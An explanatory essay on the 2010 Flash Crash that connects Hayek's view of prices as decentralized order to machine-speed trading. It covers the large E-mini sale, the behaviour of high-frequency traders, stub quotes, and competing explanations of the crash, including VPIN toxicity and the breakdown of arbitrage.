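# The 2010 Flash Crash and Market Order at Machine Speed

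## What does it mean for a market to order itself, and where does speed come in?

In the 2010 Flash Crash, US share prices fell about 5 percent within minutes on the afternoon of 6 May, then recovered almost as fast. The term "flash crash" now refers to any large price fall that reverses within minutes or less and that no news about value explains. Computer programs did much of the trading that day, as they did every day by then. The episode bears on an old idea in economics, that markets produce decentralized order, a workable pattern (here a set of prices) that arises from many separate decisions without anyone designing it. Whether the crash counts against this idea depends on exactly what its defenders have claimed.

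### Prices without a director

The best-known statement of the claim is in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), by the Austrian-British economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek observed that much of what people must know to use resources well is local and short-lived, such as which manager has an idle machine or which shipper has a steamer about to sail half empty. No central office could collect all this in time to act on it, so the people on the spot have to make the decisions. But they also need some way to fit their decisions to what is going on elsewhere, and Hayek argued that prices provide it.

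His example is tin. If somebody finds a new use for tin, or one source of supply fails, the price rises. Manufacturers who use tin use less of it, and some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. The adjustment spreads through the economy although hardly anyone involved knows what started it. Nobody issues an order, and each person needs to know only their own circumstances and a few prices.

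Hayek said that the users of tin "move in the right direction", a much weaker claim than that the resulting prices are perfect. In a later lecture he preferred the word "order" to "equilibrium" because there can be more or less order. So a few wrong prices do not refute him, and the important question is how wrong prices get and for how long.

Laboratory work supports the modest version. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how trading rules shape prices, describes a 1962 study in which Vernon Smith found that small groups of people trading by open bids and offers came close to the most efficient outcome almost at once, though none of them knew what the goods were worth to the others. In 1993 Gode and Sunder replaced the people with programs that bid at random, barred only from trades that would lose them money, and the result was nearly as efficient.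 Aldridge concludes that this efficiency comes mostly from the market's rules and little from the traders' cleverness. The finding applies only partly to share markets, because share traders don't start with a fixed private value for what they trade, as the traders in these experiments do. They take much of their idea of what a share is worth from its price.

### How a wrong price gets put right

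The tin example shows how an accurate price signal spreads, but a false one would spread the same way. If the price of tin jumped because a clerk typed an extra zero, manufacturers would still use less tin, because the price system works without their knowing why a price changed. The claim that a market orders itself must therefore include some way of correcting false prices.

*Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek 2002), the English text of a 1968 lecture, describes a process of "negative feedback" in which people's plans come to fit together because some of their expectations are disappointed. A seller who asks too much fails to sell and lowers the price. When a price is too low, someone who notices can profit by buying, which pushes the price up. In his 1945 essay, Hayek had already defended arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between places, against the common feeling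 that there is something disreputable about such gains.

For a market to correct a wrong price, someone has to notice it, satisfy themselves that it is an error and not the first sign of news they haven't heard, and then put money behind that judgement while others trade the opposite way. Checking the price is the difficult step, and it takes time. The point about time is an addition to Hayek's argument. He thought the economic problem of society was mainly one of rapid adaptation to change, but the adjustments he had in mind were "new dispositions made every day", and a day is long enough to call a supplier and ask whether a surprising price is real.

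### The order book

Modern exchanges connect Hayek's scattered traders through a limit order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell. A trader can send a limit order, which names the worst price they will accept and joins the list if nobody will trade at that price yet, or a market order, which trades at once against the best offers waiting. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) describes the trade-off between a limit order's chance of a better price and its risk of never trading. The highest waiting offer to buy is the bid, the lowest waiting offer to sell is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Under price-time priority, the order with the best price trades first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first.

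The 2010 fall began in the E-mini, the electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. A futures contract is an agreement to settle at a later date, and the E-mini settles in cash against the value of the index. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, one E-mini contract is worth $50 times the index, and its price moves in steps of a quarter of an index point, or $12.50 per contract. Here is a small E-mini order book, with invented quantities, before and after somebody sells 300 contracts by market order.

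| Price (index points) | Waiting to | Contracts before | Contracts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100.50 | sell | 60 | 60 |
| 1100.25 | sell | 40 | 40 |
| 1100.00 | buy | 50 | 0 |
| 1099.75 | buy | 80 | 0 |
| 1099.50 | buy | 120 | 0 |
| 1099.25 | buy | 100 | 50 |
| 1099.00 | buy | 150 | 150 |

Before the sale the bid is 1100.00, the ask is 1100.25 and the spread is a quarter of a point. The first 50 of the 300 contracts sell at 1100.00, the next 80 and 120 at the next two prices down, and the last 50 at 1099.25. Each trade takes place at the price of the waiting order. The seller gets 1099.61 on average, which is $5,875 less in total than if all 300 had sold at the original bid. The bid is now 1099.25 and the spread has grown to a full point, although nobody has changed their mind about what the index is worth.

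How far the price falls depends on market depth, the quantity waiting in the book. Depth is one measure of liquidity, which is how much people can trade quickly without moving the price much. Suppose four-fifths of the buy orders had vanished just before the sale, leaving 100 contracts across the five levels. The same 300-contract order would use up all five levels and still have 200 contracts to sell at whatever lower bids remained.

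The buyers' response illustrates the corrective half of Hayek's claim on a small scale. If they judge that the seller merely needed cash, they post new orders near 1100 and the gap in the order book fills. If they suspect that the seller had learned something, they stay away or bid lower, and they may be right to. The book gives them little help in deciding. The E-mini's exchange publishes the quantities waiting within ten price steps of the last trade, as Kirilenko and colleagues describe, but never the traders' names, so a gap left by a pension fund raising cash looks the same as one left by a seller with bad news.

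### Market makers and arbitrage

Buyers and sellers seldom arrive at the same moment, so market makers offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the difference between the two prices, called the spread. In the book above, buying at 1100.00 and selling at 1100.25 earns $12.50 a contract. The danger for a market maker is trading with someone better informed and being left with contracts bought just before the price drops. In the standard theory, which Aldridge traces to Glosten and Milgrom in 1985, the spread partly compensates market makers for that risk.

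Market makers limit the risk by holding very little. Kirilenko and colleagues used the full trading records of the E-mini for 3 to 6 May 2010 to identify the accounts that kept buying and selling without building up a large position. The E-mini had the highest dollar trading volume of any US share-index product, yet the combined net holding of these accounts never exceeded 6,000 contracts over the four days, or about $300 million at the paper's rough figure of $50,000 each. Market makers can therefore hold what others sell only for a short while before someone else has to buy it.

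A different group of traders, arbitrageurs, keeps the E-mini's price in line with the prices of the underlying shares. Investors can also buy the S&P 500 through SPY, an exchange-traded fund whose shares trade like any company's. If heavy selling brings E-mini contracts on offer at 1099.50 while SPY still trades at the equivalent of 1100, an arbitrageur can buy the E-mini and sell SPY at the same moment. Interest and dividends aside, the trade locks in half a point, or $25 a contract before costs, whichever way the index moves afterwards. The buying raises the E-mini's price and the selling lowers SPY's until the two match. Other arbitrageurs do the same between SPY and the individual shares.

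Arbitrage is the most reliable form of decentralized order, and programs do it better than people. But an arbitrageur checks only that two prices agree. When the futures price has fallen for no good reason, arbitrage brings it back part of the way and pushes share prices down to meet it.

Even this agreement between prices holds only down to a certain timescale. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) compares exchange data millisecond by millisecond and finds that price correlations that hold on a human timescale break down completely at high frequency. One price always moves first. Citing this research, the Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, reports that the typical gap between the prices of the E-mini and SPY lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011.

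### From the floor to the algorithm

Until October 2006, traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled most of the business in its listed shares by hand. The central figures were the specialists, dealers who had privileges of time and place on the floor in return for obligations to maintain the quality of the market. The *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a review by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share markets, reports that the exchange took 10.1 seconds on average to carry out a small, immediately tradable order in January 2005 and 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over roughly the same years, daily trades in NYSE-listed shares rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million, while the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268. The computers of some exchanges were answering orders in less than a thousandth of a second.

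The firms that replaced the specialists became known as high-frequency traders (HFTs). The SEC noted that the term had no settled definition, but it usually means a firm whose programs trade very often, hold small positions briefly and react in milliseconds or less. These firms pay to place their computers next to the exchange's to cut latency, the delay between an event and their order reaching the exchange. Estimates of their share of US equity trading in 2010 varied widely but were typically half or more. Many worked as a new kind of market maker that might cancel 90 percent or more of its orders, often within a second, and generally had none of the specialists' obligations to the market.

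In January 2010, less than four months before the crash, the SEC asked the public whether the liquidity supplied by high-frequency firms was "phantom liquidity" that would disappear when investors most needed it. It also suggested that many such firms together might produce a fairly stable market, in which the quantities on offer changed rapidly but prices hardly moved. Early research was mostly favorable to high-frequency trading. Aldridge cites work showing that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative, and a 2014 paper by Brogaard and colleagues which found that high-frequency traders tend to trade against temporary price errors and in the direction of lasting changes. If that is right, machines now do some of the price correction that Hayek's argument requires.

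### Adjustment speed and correction time

Two lengths of time matter from here on. Adjustment speed is how quickly traders or their programs change orders and prices in response to events. Correction time is how long people need to notice an error, check it and act on it. On the old trading floor the two could not differ much, because the specialist who moved a price was also there to see that it looked odd. Matched speeds did not guarantee good judgment, and the market still crashed in 1929, when people traded by hand.

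Automation made trading much faster than human judgment. Budish reports in *The Empirics of High Frequency Trading* that when several firms race to act on the same price change in large British shares, the race most often lasts 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a light coming on, which is long enough for 25,000 such races in a row. Finding out that there is no news behind a fall in price can take many minutes, because a person has to search for news and fail to find any.

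The gap does not necessarily do harm. Programs also correct errors, as arbitrage shows, and slow investors can decide in advance. A fund that would gladly buy 5 percent below today's price can leave a limit order there in the morning, and the order will trade at machine speed if the price falls that far. But if real news makes that price wrong, the order becomes a stale quote, and a faster trader will hit it before the fund can cancel, a practice known as sniping. This gives slow investors a reason to leave few such orders.

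An arbitrage program can detect a pricing error only by comparing one price with another. When the index future, the index fund and the shares all fall together, that comparison doesn't reveal the error. Somebody has to judge what American companies are worth and risk money on that judgment while prices are still falling. If that somebody is a person, does decentralized order depend on prices moving slowly enough for people to correct them?

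## What happened on 6 May 2010?

On 6 May, the E-mini fell to its low in less than five minutes. In September, almost five months later, the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published their explanation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commissioners took no view on the findings. The staff gave all times in US Eastern time.

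Their account of the E-mini rests on better records than their account of individual shares. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), by an SEC official who worked on the analysis, describes how the staff did it. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so the CFTC had all the relevant data within a few weeks. Shares trade on many exchanges, each with its own data format, and an SEC team needed three months to bring the records into one database. Even then the staff mostly worked minute by minute, because people who knew the data warned them that nobody could reconstruct share trading to the millisecond. They filled some of the gaps with long interviews at trading firms. Their account therefore follows the E-mini second by second, but is coarser for individual shares and relies more on what the firms told the staff about themselves.

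### A thinning market

The day began with bad news from Europe, where investors feared that the Greek government would default. The yearly cost of insuring Greek government debt rose from about 8.4 to 9.4 percent of the amount insured, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Around 1 p.m. the euro began to fall sharply. By 2:30 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was down about 2.5 percent, and the VIX, a measure of how much movement in the S&P 500 option traders expect, had risen 22.5 percent since the market opened. The CFTC and SEC staff considered the day bad up to this point, but not extraordinary.

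But the E-mini's order book was thinning. Berman estimated that the buy orders waiting in it fell from about 100,000 contracts in the early morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon. CFTC and SEC staff found that their value fell from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion by 2:30. Buy orders for SPY, the index fund, fell by only a fifth over the same hours.

Traders could see little of this. Market depth within about a tenth of a percent of the current price stayed stable through the morning and most of the afternoon, and Berman suggested that this may be why the spread stayed narrow too. With the index near 1,130, a tenth of a percent is a little over one point, or four to five price steps. The missing orders were further down the book, where only a very large seller would have needed them, so somebody selling 50 contracts would have noticed nothing unusual.

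### The order to sell 75,000 contracts

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its large portfolio of shares. If share prices fell further, the company would gain on the futures some of what it lost on the shares. The staff did not name the company, but officials told the New York Times that it was Waddell & Reed Financial, of Kansas, according to an article quoted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The company said it had sold because it worried that the European crisis would spread to the United States.

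A seller of that size can ask a dealer to find buyers for the whole block, enter orders by hand over the day, or use an algorithm. The company chose an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume. If 20,000 contracts had traded in the last minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next one, and if 100,000 had traded, it would try to sell 9,000. Tying sales to volume is meant to limit a seller's effect on the price by keeping its sales a small share of trading. But the company had set no minimum price and no minimum time over which to spread the sales.

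The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of 2010. Only two single-day sales in the previous twelve months had been as large, and the same company had made one of them. For that earlier sale, it combined manual orders with several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

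If 75,000 contracts were 9 percent of the volume, the market traded more than 800,000 contracts in those 20 minutes, or about 40,000 a minute. The market seemed easily big enough by volume, the only measure the program used. Yet when the program started, the buy orders waiting in the book totaled fewer than 50,000 contracts. Volume counts every completed trade, including repeated resales of the same contract. The staff therefore warned that heavy volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity, especially when prices are swinging.

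At first, high-frequency traders (HFTs) and other intermediaries, arbitrageurs, and what the staff called fundamental buyers, meaning investors who wanted to keep the contracts, absorbed the sales. The HFTs built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, about the most they normally held. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these aggressively, filling waiting buy orders instead of posting their own offers. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, so almost all their buying and selling canceled out. The extra volume made the fund's program sell faster, although in the staff's view fundamental buyers and arbitrageurs had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold.

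### Fourteen seconds of hot potato

The E-mini's price fell about 3 percent in those four minutes. SPY also fell about 3 percent, because arbitrageurs who bought the future sold SPY or the underlying shares against it. Meanwhile the buy side of the E-mini's order book kept shrinking, from 15,000 contracts at 2:40 to about 1,000 some four minutes later, by Berman's figures.

Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, HFTs traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all the volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The staff called this a "hot-potato" effect. If a firm that wants to get rid of 100 contracts sells them to a second firm, which sells them to a third, which sells them back to the first, the exchange records 300 contracts of trading, but each firm holds what it held at the start. The trades are real, but none of them transfers the contracts to a buyer who intends to keep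 them. Each trade also counted toward the volume that set the pace of the fund's selling.

The price dropped a further 1.7 percent in about 15 seconds, to 1,056, its low for the day. By then, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the whole book, around 1 percent of the morning's quantity. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts and still had 40,000 to sell, nearly forty times what the remaining buy orders could absorb.

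Buyers were still active. CFTC and SEC staff calculated that from 2:32 to 2:45, fundamental buyers bought about 50,000 contracts net, ten times as many as in the same minutes of the three previous days. Fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 net, fifteen times the usual amount. The difference of about 30,000 contracts was far more than the market makers ever held, so others must have bought most of them, most likely the arbitrageurs.

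### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, paused trading in it for five seconds. The exchange's Stop Logic system triggered the pause automatically. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a stated level. When many of these sit close together, each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. Stop Logic checks whether the latest price would start such a chain, and pauses trading if the chain would carry the price outside a fixed range, which for the E-mini was six points either way. According to the preliminary report by CFTC and SEC staff, the system had paused the E-mini several times during the financial crisis in autumn 2008.

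During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and more buyers came forward. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and soon began to rise. The E-mini reached 1,096 by 2:50 and 1,118 by 2:53, almost 6 percent above its low less than eight minutes earlier. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so it sold more than half of its 75,000 contracts as the price rose. The Dow, which had fallen as low as 9,872.57, almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, finished the day at 10,520.32, a loss of 3.2 percent.

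The price rebounded within seconds after the pause. It is harder to say whether the pause caused the rebound, because the price might have been about to turn anyway.

### A penny a share

Many individual shares hit their lows after the E-mini stopped falling at 2:45:28, including those of all 30 Dow companies listed in the preliminary report. Walmart's low came one second later, a gap too small to mean much given the state of the share data. Kraft Foods reached its low at 2:47:59, when the E-mini had been recovering for more than two minutes.

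The staff described this as a second liquidity crisis. Many firms that normally supplied liquidity had systems that paused trading automatically after sudden price moves, and a number of these did so at about 2:45. The firms then had to decide whether to continue. Some market makers widened their spreads, some offered less liquidity, and a significant number withdrew completely. A few went back to trading by hand but could follow only some of the stocks they usually traded, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Other dealers, who ordinarily fill small investors' orders out of their own holdings, began sending most or all of these orders to the public exchanges, where they competed with other orders for the few remaining bids.

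Market makers who had stopped trading still had quotes in the book. They had to post offers to buy and sell at all times, so a market maker who did not want to trade could post a bid of one cent and an ask of $100,000. Traders call these stub quotes, and nobody expects them to trade. But if every ordinary bid has gone, a market order to sell will trade at one cent. Many small investors' stop-loss orders turned into market orders during these minutes.

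CFTC and SEC staff sorted the trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 by how far each price was from the same share's price at 2:40. Grouped into wider bands, their counts look like this:

| Trade price compared with 2:40 p.m. | Trades | Shares (millions) | Average price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 90% higher | 1,205 | 0.3 | $1,706 |
| 10% to 90% higher | 12,099 | 3.6 | $18.41 |
| Within 10% | 7,020,201 | 1,956.8 | $28.34 |
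| 10% to 50% lower | 85,444 | 29.3 | $22.09 |
| 50% to 90% lower | 4,645 | 1.4 | $11.70 |
| More than 90% lower | 11,510 | 3.6 | $0.16 |

About 98 percent of the shares traded within 10 percent of their earlier price, so most people who sold in those 20 minutes did no worse than on an ordinary bad day. Below that, trades become rarer as the losses grow, until the last row, where the count more than doubles. This fits the staff's account of stub quotes, since there was little to stop a share's price from falling to a cent once the ordinary bids had gone. A few thousand shares sold at around $100,000 each would account for nearly all the money in the top row.

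Exchange-traded funds fared worst, making up about 70 percent of the securities that fell by 60 percent or more. A fund that holds a basket of shares should be worth roughly what the basket is worth, so anyone who bought one for a few cents and sold the shares it held at close to their usual prices stood to make an enormous profit. But for some minutes, in some funds, the kind of arbitrage that had kept the prices of the E-mini and SPY together did not happen.

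Some extreme prices did not come from stub quotes. Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods and one of the largest American companies, fell to $39.37 at 2:47:15, which was 36 percent below its price at 2:40. In Berman's minute-by-minute account, the price was down 23 percent in the minute before the low, and almost 500,000 shares traded in the minute of the low. About $25 million would have bought all those shares at the 23 percent discount, but nobody in the entire market put it up in time. Within the next five minutes, the price rose by more than 25 percent.

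By about 3:00 most shares were back at ordinary prices. After the close, the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price 60 percent or more away from the 2:40 price. This undid over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities, many of them from small investors' orders. Trades closer to the 2:40 price stood. By preliminary counts, these included about 23,000 trades at 20 to 60 percent below that price, among them the sales of Procter & Gamble at its low. The people who sold those shares did not benefit when the price recovered within minutes.

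### What the staff inferred

The prices, times and quantities come from the exchanges' records, which are close to complete for the E-mini. The links between the events are the staff's interpretation. The staff knew in May that one trader had sold 75,000 contracts, but, as Berman recalled, they thought it premature to give the sale a leading role in their account, since about half of the contracts were sold after 2:45, while the price was recovering. By September, their account began with the sale.

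A second-by-second CFTC study of other traders' behavior changed the staff's minds. The fund's individual sales did not match every price move, and Berman said the staff's job would have been a lot easier if they had. By his account, the order changed what other traders did, and the effect took a few minutes to spread through the market. This is a claim about why other firms' programs made thousands of decisions, and the order book is good evidence of what those programs did but much weaker evidence of why.

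The staff were more tentative about the last 15 seconds of the fall, writing only that the drop "may be symptomatic" of prices moving too fast for long-term buyers and arbitrageurs, who were either unable or unwilling to step in. The order book looks the same whether a fund manager has too little correction time to react or sees the price and decides not to buy. In May the staff had found no evidence of a typing error, computer hacking or terrorism, though they could not completely rule them out.

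The order of the two crises is better established. The staff found that liquidity ran out first in the E-mini and then in the shares. Minute-by-minute data can establish this order when the two low points are at least a minute apart, but they cannot show which market moved first within a given second. No record can show what would have happened if the fund had again taken five hours to sell, and much of the later argument about the crash has depended on that question.

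## What caused the crash?

Since 2010, regulators, exchanges, academics and prosecutors have offered several explanations for the fall in the E-mini. They disagree partly because they use "cause" to mean different things. An order can set off a fall, other traders' reactions can deepen it, and a thin order book can make the market unable to cope with either. Two of these explanations can both be true unless one implies that the crash would have happened without the cause given in the other.

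### The large order and its critics

The SEC and CFTC staff concluded that the fund company's program to sell 75,000 contracts triggered the crash, and that other traders' reactions caused much of the damage. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, thought their report showed there was "no one culprit". But in *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) said the markets "went into shock" when the sale began.

The CME, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, defended its customer's orders as a legitimate hedge for a $75 billion portfolio, placed after market sentiment had already turned. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program was running.

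The CME's figures are right, but they compare the sale with total volume, as the fund's program did, and hot-potato trading had inflated that volume. It is better to compare the sale with the trading of investors who meant to keep their positions. Kirilenko and colleagues calculated that these investors sold 33,944 more contracts than they bought during the fall. The fund had sold about 35,000 by the end of the fall. Without the fund's sales, and with everyone else trading as they did, long-term buying and selling would have almost balanced. Others would have traded differently, since some bought because the price was falling and some sold for the same reason, but the sale was still easily large enough to matter.

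CME Group also argued that its market had steadied the others. It compared how far the E-mini and SPY, the index fund, moved within each minute. The ranges were similar at first, but between about 2:45 and 2:50 the E-mini's fell to as little as a fifth of SPY's, which CME took as a sign of a deeper order book. By then the E-mini had been through its five-second pause and was recovering. The staff's claim was about the minutes before the pause, when, by CME's own figures, the E-mini was no steadier than SPY.

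Nanex, a market data company, rejected the trigger that the staff had identified. Its chief executive, Eric Hunsader, blamed a single trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. The sale used up the bids at all ten price levels that traders could see. The prices of index funds and shares then had to adjust at once, and in Hunsader's view the burst of data overwhelmed the systems that process it. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, replied that the two agencies had enough information to determine the cause.

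A sale like the one Hunsader described may well have happened. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the CFTC's trading records list trades in order but time them only to the second, and confidentiality rules kept researchers from publishing what any single account did. But the trader in his story was selling contracts bought from the fund moments earlier. If the story is true, the sale was one violent reaction to the large order, and the order remains part of the explanation.

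Nanex's other, more serious objection was that the fund's program only posted offers for others to accept and never sold to the bids waiting in the book. Selling that way puts much less direct pressure on the price. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the fund's trades, found that only half of its sell orders were limit orders. The other half were market orders, which sell to the waiting bids.

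### What sixteen accounts did

The most detailed evidence on the reactions comes from a 2017 study in the *Journal of Finance* by Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, who had the records of over 15,000 accounts. E-mini traders carry no official labels, so the researchers sorted the accounts by behavior. They counted an account as an intermediary if it traded at least 10 contracts on one of the three days before the crash, ended those days holding on average no more than 5 percent of what it had traded, and stayed close to its end-of-day position minute by minute. About 200 accounts qualified. The researchers classed the 16 that traded most often as HFTs, because activity dropped sharply between the 16th and the 17th, and the rest as market makers.

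They assigned these labels from trading on 3 to 5 May and kept them for 6 May. Otherwise, an HFT that panicked and built up a large position during the crash would have dropped out of the HFT group, and the group would have looked calm.

The 16 high-frequency trading (HFT) accounts did 34 percent of the trading on the earlier days and 29 percent on 6 May, when they traded more than 1.4 million contracts. Yet their combined holding never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, roughly a twentieth of what the fund wanted to sell. The market makers' combined holding never exceeded 1,500 contracts. In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the HFTs could not have prevented the fall without dramatically altering their strategies.

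The researchers then tested whether the HFTs traded differently in the crash, using this regression for each group:

Δy(t) = α + φ·Δy(t−1) + δ·y(t−1) + Σ β(i)·Δp(t−i) + ε(t), with i running from 0 to 20

Here y(t) is the number of contracts the group holds in second t, Δy(t) is the change from the previous second, and Δp is the change in price, in steps of a quarter point. The coefficient δ measures how quickly the group reduces its holdings. The coefficient β(0) is the number of contracts the group adds in a second when the price rises by one step, and the other βs measure its response to price changes up to 20 seconds old. The last term, ε(t), is the part of Δy(t) that the equation doesn't explain. The researchers added separate terms for the fall and the recovery to see whether the coefficients changed.

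This table gives their same-second results, turned round to show what each group did when the price *fell* by one step.

| Period | HFTs | Market makers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 May, outside the crash | sold 31 contracts | bought 15 |
| The fall, 2:32 to 2:45 | sold 33 | bought 1 |
| The recovery, 2:45 to 3:08 | bought 9 | bought 1 |

Market makers normally bought in the same second that the price fell, but they nearly stopped doing so during the crash. High-frequency traders normally sold as the price fell and kept doing so during the crash, changing their behavior only in the recovery.

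HFTs usually sold into a falling price, so the finding that they traded as usual is a weak defense of them. In calm trading this may do little harm, since a fall of one step soon gives way to a rise, but on 6 May the price kept falling. The HFTs sold only about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, compared with the fund's 35,000, but by the time of the pause the whole book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050. The market makers held on to what they had bought until after the pause. According to the December 2010 version of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues, the market makers appeared to suffer significant losses, while the HFTs seemed to do even better than usual.

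The test also has limited power, so the researchers could have missed a moderate change in the HFTs' trading during the fall, even though they found no sign of one. The fall lasted less than 14 minutes, and the margin of error is wide enough that the HFTs' same-second response could have been anywhere from about 40 percent weaker than usual to 50 percent stronger. The whole equation explains only about 2 percent of the second-to-second variation in the HFTs' holdings.

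### How the verdict on high-frequency traders changed

Kirilenko and colleagues softened their conclusion about blame over several versions of their study. In December 2010, they wrote that HFTs "did not trigger the Flash Crash" but that their responses to the selling "exacerbated market volatility". In the May 2014 abstract, they wrote that HFTs "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it by demanding immediacy", meaning the ability to trade at once. They argued that HFTs take the last few contracts available at a price just before it moves, which makes trading costlier for everyone slower. In the abstract of the 2017 version, they did not address responsibility and reported only that the HFTs' trading pattern "did not change when prices fell".

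The evidence for the 2014 charge is still in the published article. On 6 May, HFTs did 39 percent of the selling into waiting bids in the last 100 contracts before the best bid dropped, compared with 26 percent of such selling overall. On the three ordinary days before, the figures were 55 and 34 percent. HFTs were therefore unusually active just before the price moved, but the gap was smaller on the day of the crash. The article now describes the pattern as consistent with sniping, and leaves open whether it made the crash worse.

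All three versions report that HFTs kept trading as usual during the fall, but the wording changed on whether firms contribute to a crash by doing what they always do. The answer depends on the alternative. HFTs made the fall worse compared with a market in which they stopped selling at 2:41. But in a market without HFTs, the fund would also have lost some of its first buyers, and these records cannot show who would have replaced them.

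The study and the staff report are not independent, because the staff based part of their account of the E-mini on the study's first version. Few others can check either one. Kirilenko and colleagues reported in 2014 that the CFTC had cut off academic access to the data after their first results came out, and thought it unlikely that other researchers would ever validate their findings.

### Did toxic order flow give a warning?

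David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara looked for the cause in the hours before the sale. They call order flow "toxic" when market makers are likely to lose money to better-informed traders. If the flow becomes toxic enough, market makers leave, and even an ordinary sale can move the price a long way.

Nobody can directly observe what traders know, so the economists built a measure from imbalances between buying and selling, called VPIN (volume-synchronized probability of informed trading). They divide trading into buckets of equal volume, each about a fiftieth of an average day's. In each bucket, they estimate the difference between the volume from eager buyers and the volume from eager sellers. VPIN is the sum of these differences over the last 50 buckets, divided by the total volume in them. If every bucket of 50,000 contracts held 35,000 contracts of selling and 15,000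 of buying, VPIN would be 0.4. They use volume instead of clock time because they expect informed traders to be active when trading is heavy.

By their calculations, VPIN was in the top tenth of its usual range before noon on 6 May, and by 2:30 it was higher than at any earlier time in the E-mini's history. If this is right, the fund's order hit a market that was already failing, and the measure could have warned traders and regulators.

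Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). They found that VPIN reached its record after the crash, not before it, and that it predicted short-run volatility poorly. Its limited predictive power came mostly from a mechanical link with trading intensity.

Much of the dispute is about how to tell buying from selling. Easley and his colleagues look at how the price changed over a short interval instead of classifying each trade. They treat most of the volume as buying if the price rose a lot, and as selling if it fell a lot, so any large price move looks like a large imbalance, whoever started the trades. In a later paper, Andersen and Bondarenko used exchange data that let them classify nearly every trade correctly, and the measure then moved in the opposite direction from the original.

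Easley and his colleagues replied that their critics had not computed the measure as published. They also argued that knowing who started a trade is less useful than it used to be, because informed traders now often post limit orders and wait. This is a reasonable point, and Kirilenko's figures support it in part, since even the HFTs took waiting orders in only about half of their trading. But it doesn't answer the objection that the measure may be detecting volatility rather than information.

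The toxicity account combines two claims. The first is that the E-mini's order book thinned for hours before the fund started selling, which order book data show without relying on VPIN. The second, that informed trading drove the buyers away, rests on VPIN and remains unproven. Market makers may also have pulled back simply because prices were moving more or because they were worried about Europe.

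### When the arbitrage link broke

In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), Menkveld and Yueshen argued instead that the arbitrage connecting markets broke down, leaving the large seller dependent on buyers in only one market.

Arbitrage normally lets buyers of SPY or the underlying shares help absorb a large order to sell E-minis. If the arbitrageurs stop, only buyers in the E-mini's own order book can absorb the order, and the price falls further.

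The two economists could not observe each arbitrageur's decisions, so they measured how far prices for the same thing differed between trading venues. They used a standard statistical test, of the kind factories use to detect a machine drifting out of tolerance, to mark when the differences became abnormal. According to Menkveld's *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, this happened seconds before the crash in the E-mini and SPY, and also in the 31 shares in the index that fell hardest. The price of shares in 3M, an industrial company, moved well away on the BATS exchange from the price elsewhere just before the shares plunged.

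Yueshen described the consequences for the fund in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. At the widest point, a trader could have bought the E-mini and sold SPY at a price more than 1 percent higher, making more than $500 a contract before costs. In normal trading, programs close gaps worth a few dollars within milliseconds. The fund sold most of its 75,000 contracts after the link broke, and the economists estimate that this cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2 to 6 percent of the sale.

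An unclaimed profit of that size is strong evidence that arbitrage had failed by then, but the evidence that it failed first is weaker. A price gap can open because arbitrageurs have left or because prices are moving too fast for them to keep up, and the authors call their evidence "suggestive". Kirilenko and colleagues found that most of the contracts that long-term investors didn't absorb during the fall went to traders who were probably arbitraging between the E-mini and shares. Arbitrage must therefore have worked for much of the fall, passing the selling on to the share market. Its breakdown can help explain why the last part of the fall was so steep and why the futures recovered more slowly than SPY, but it can't explain the first several minutes.

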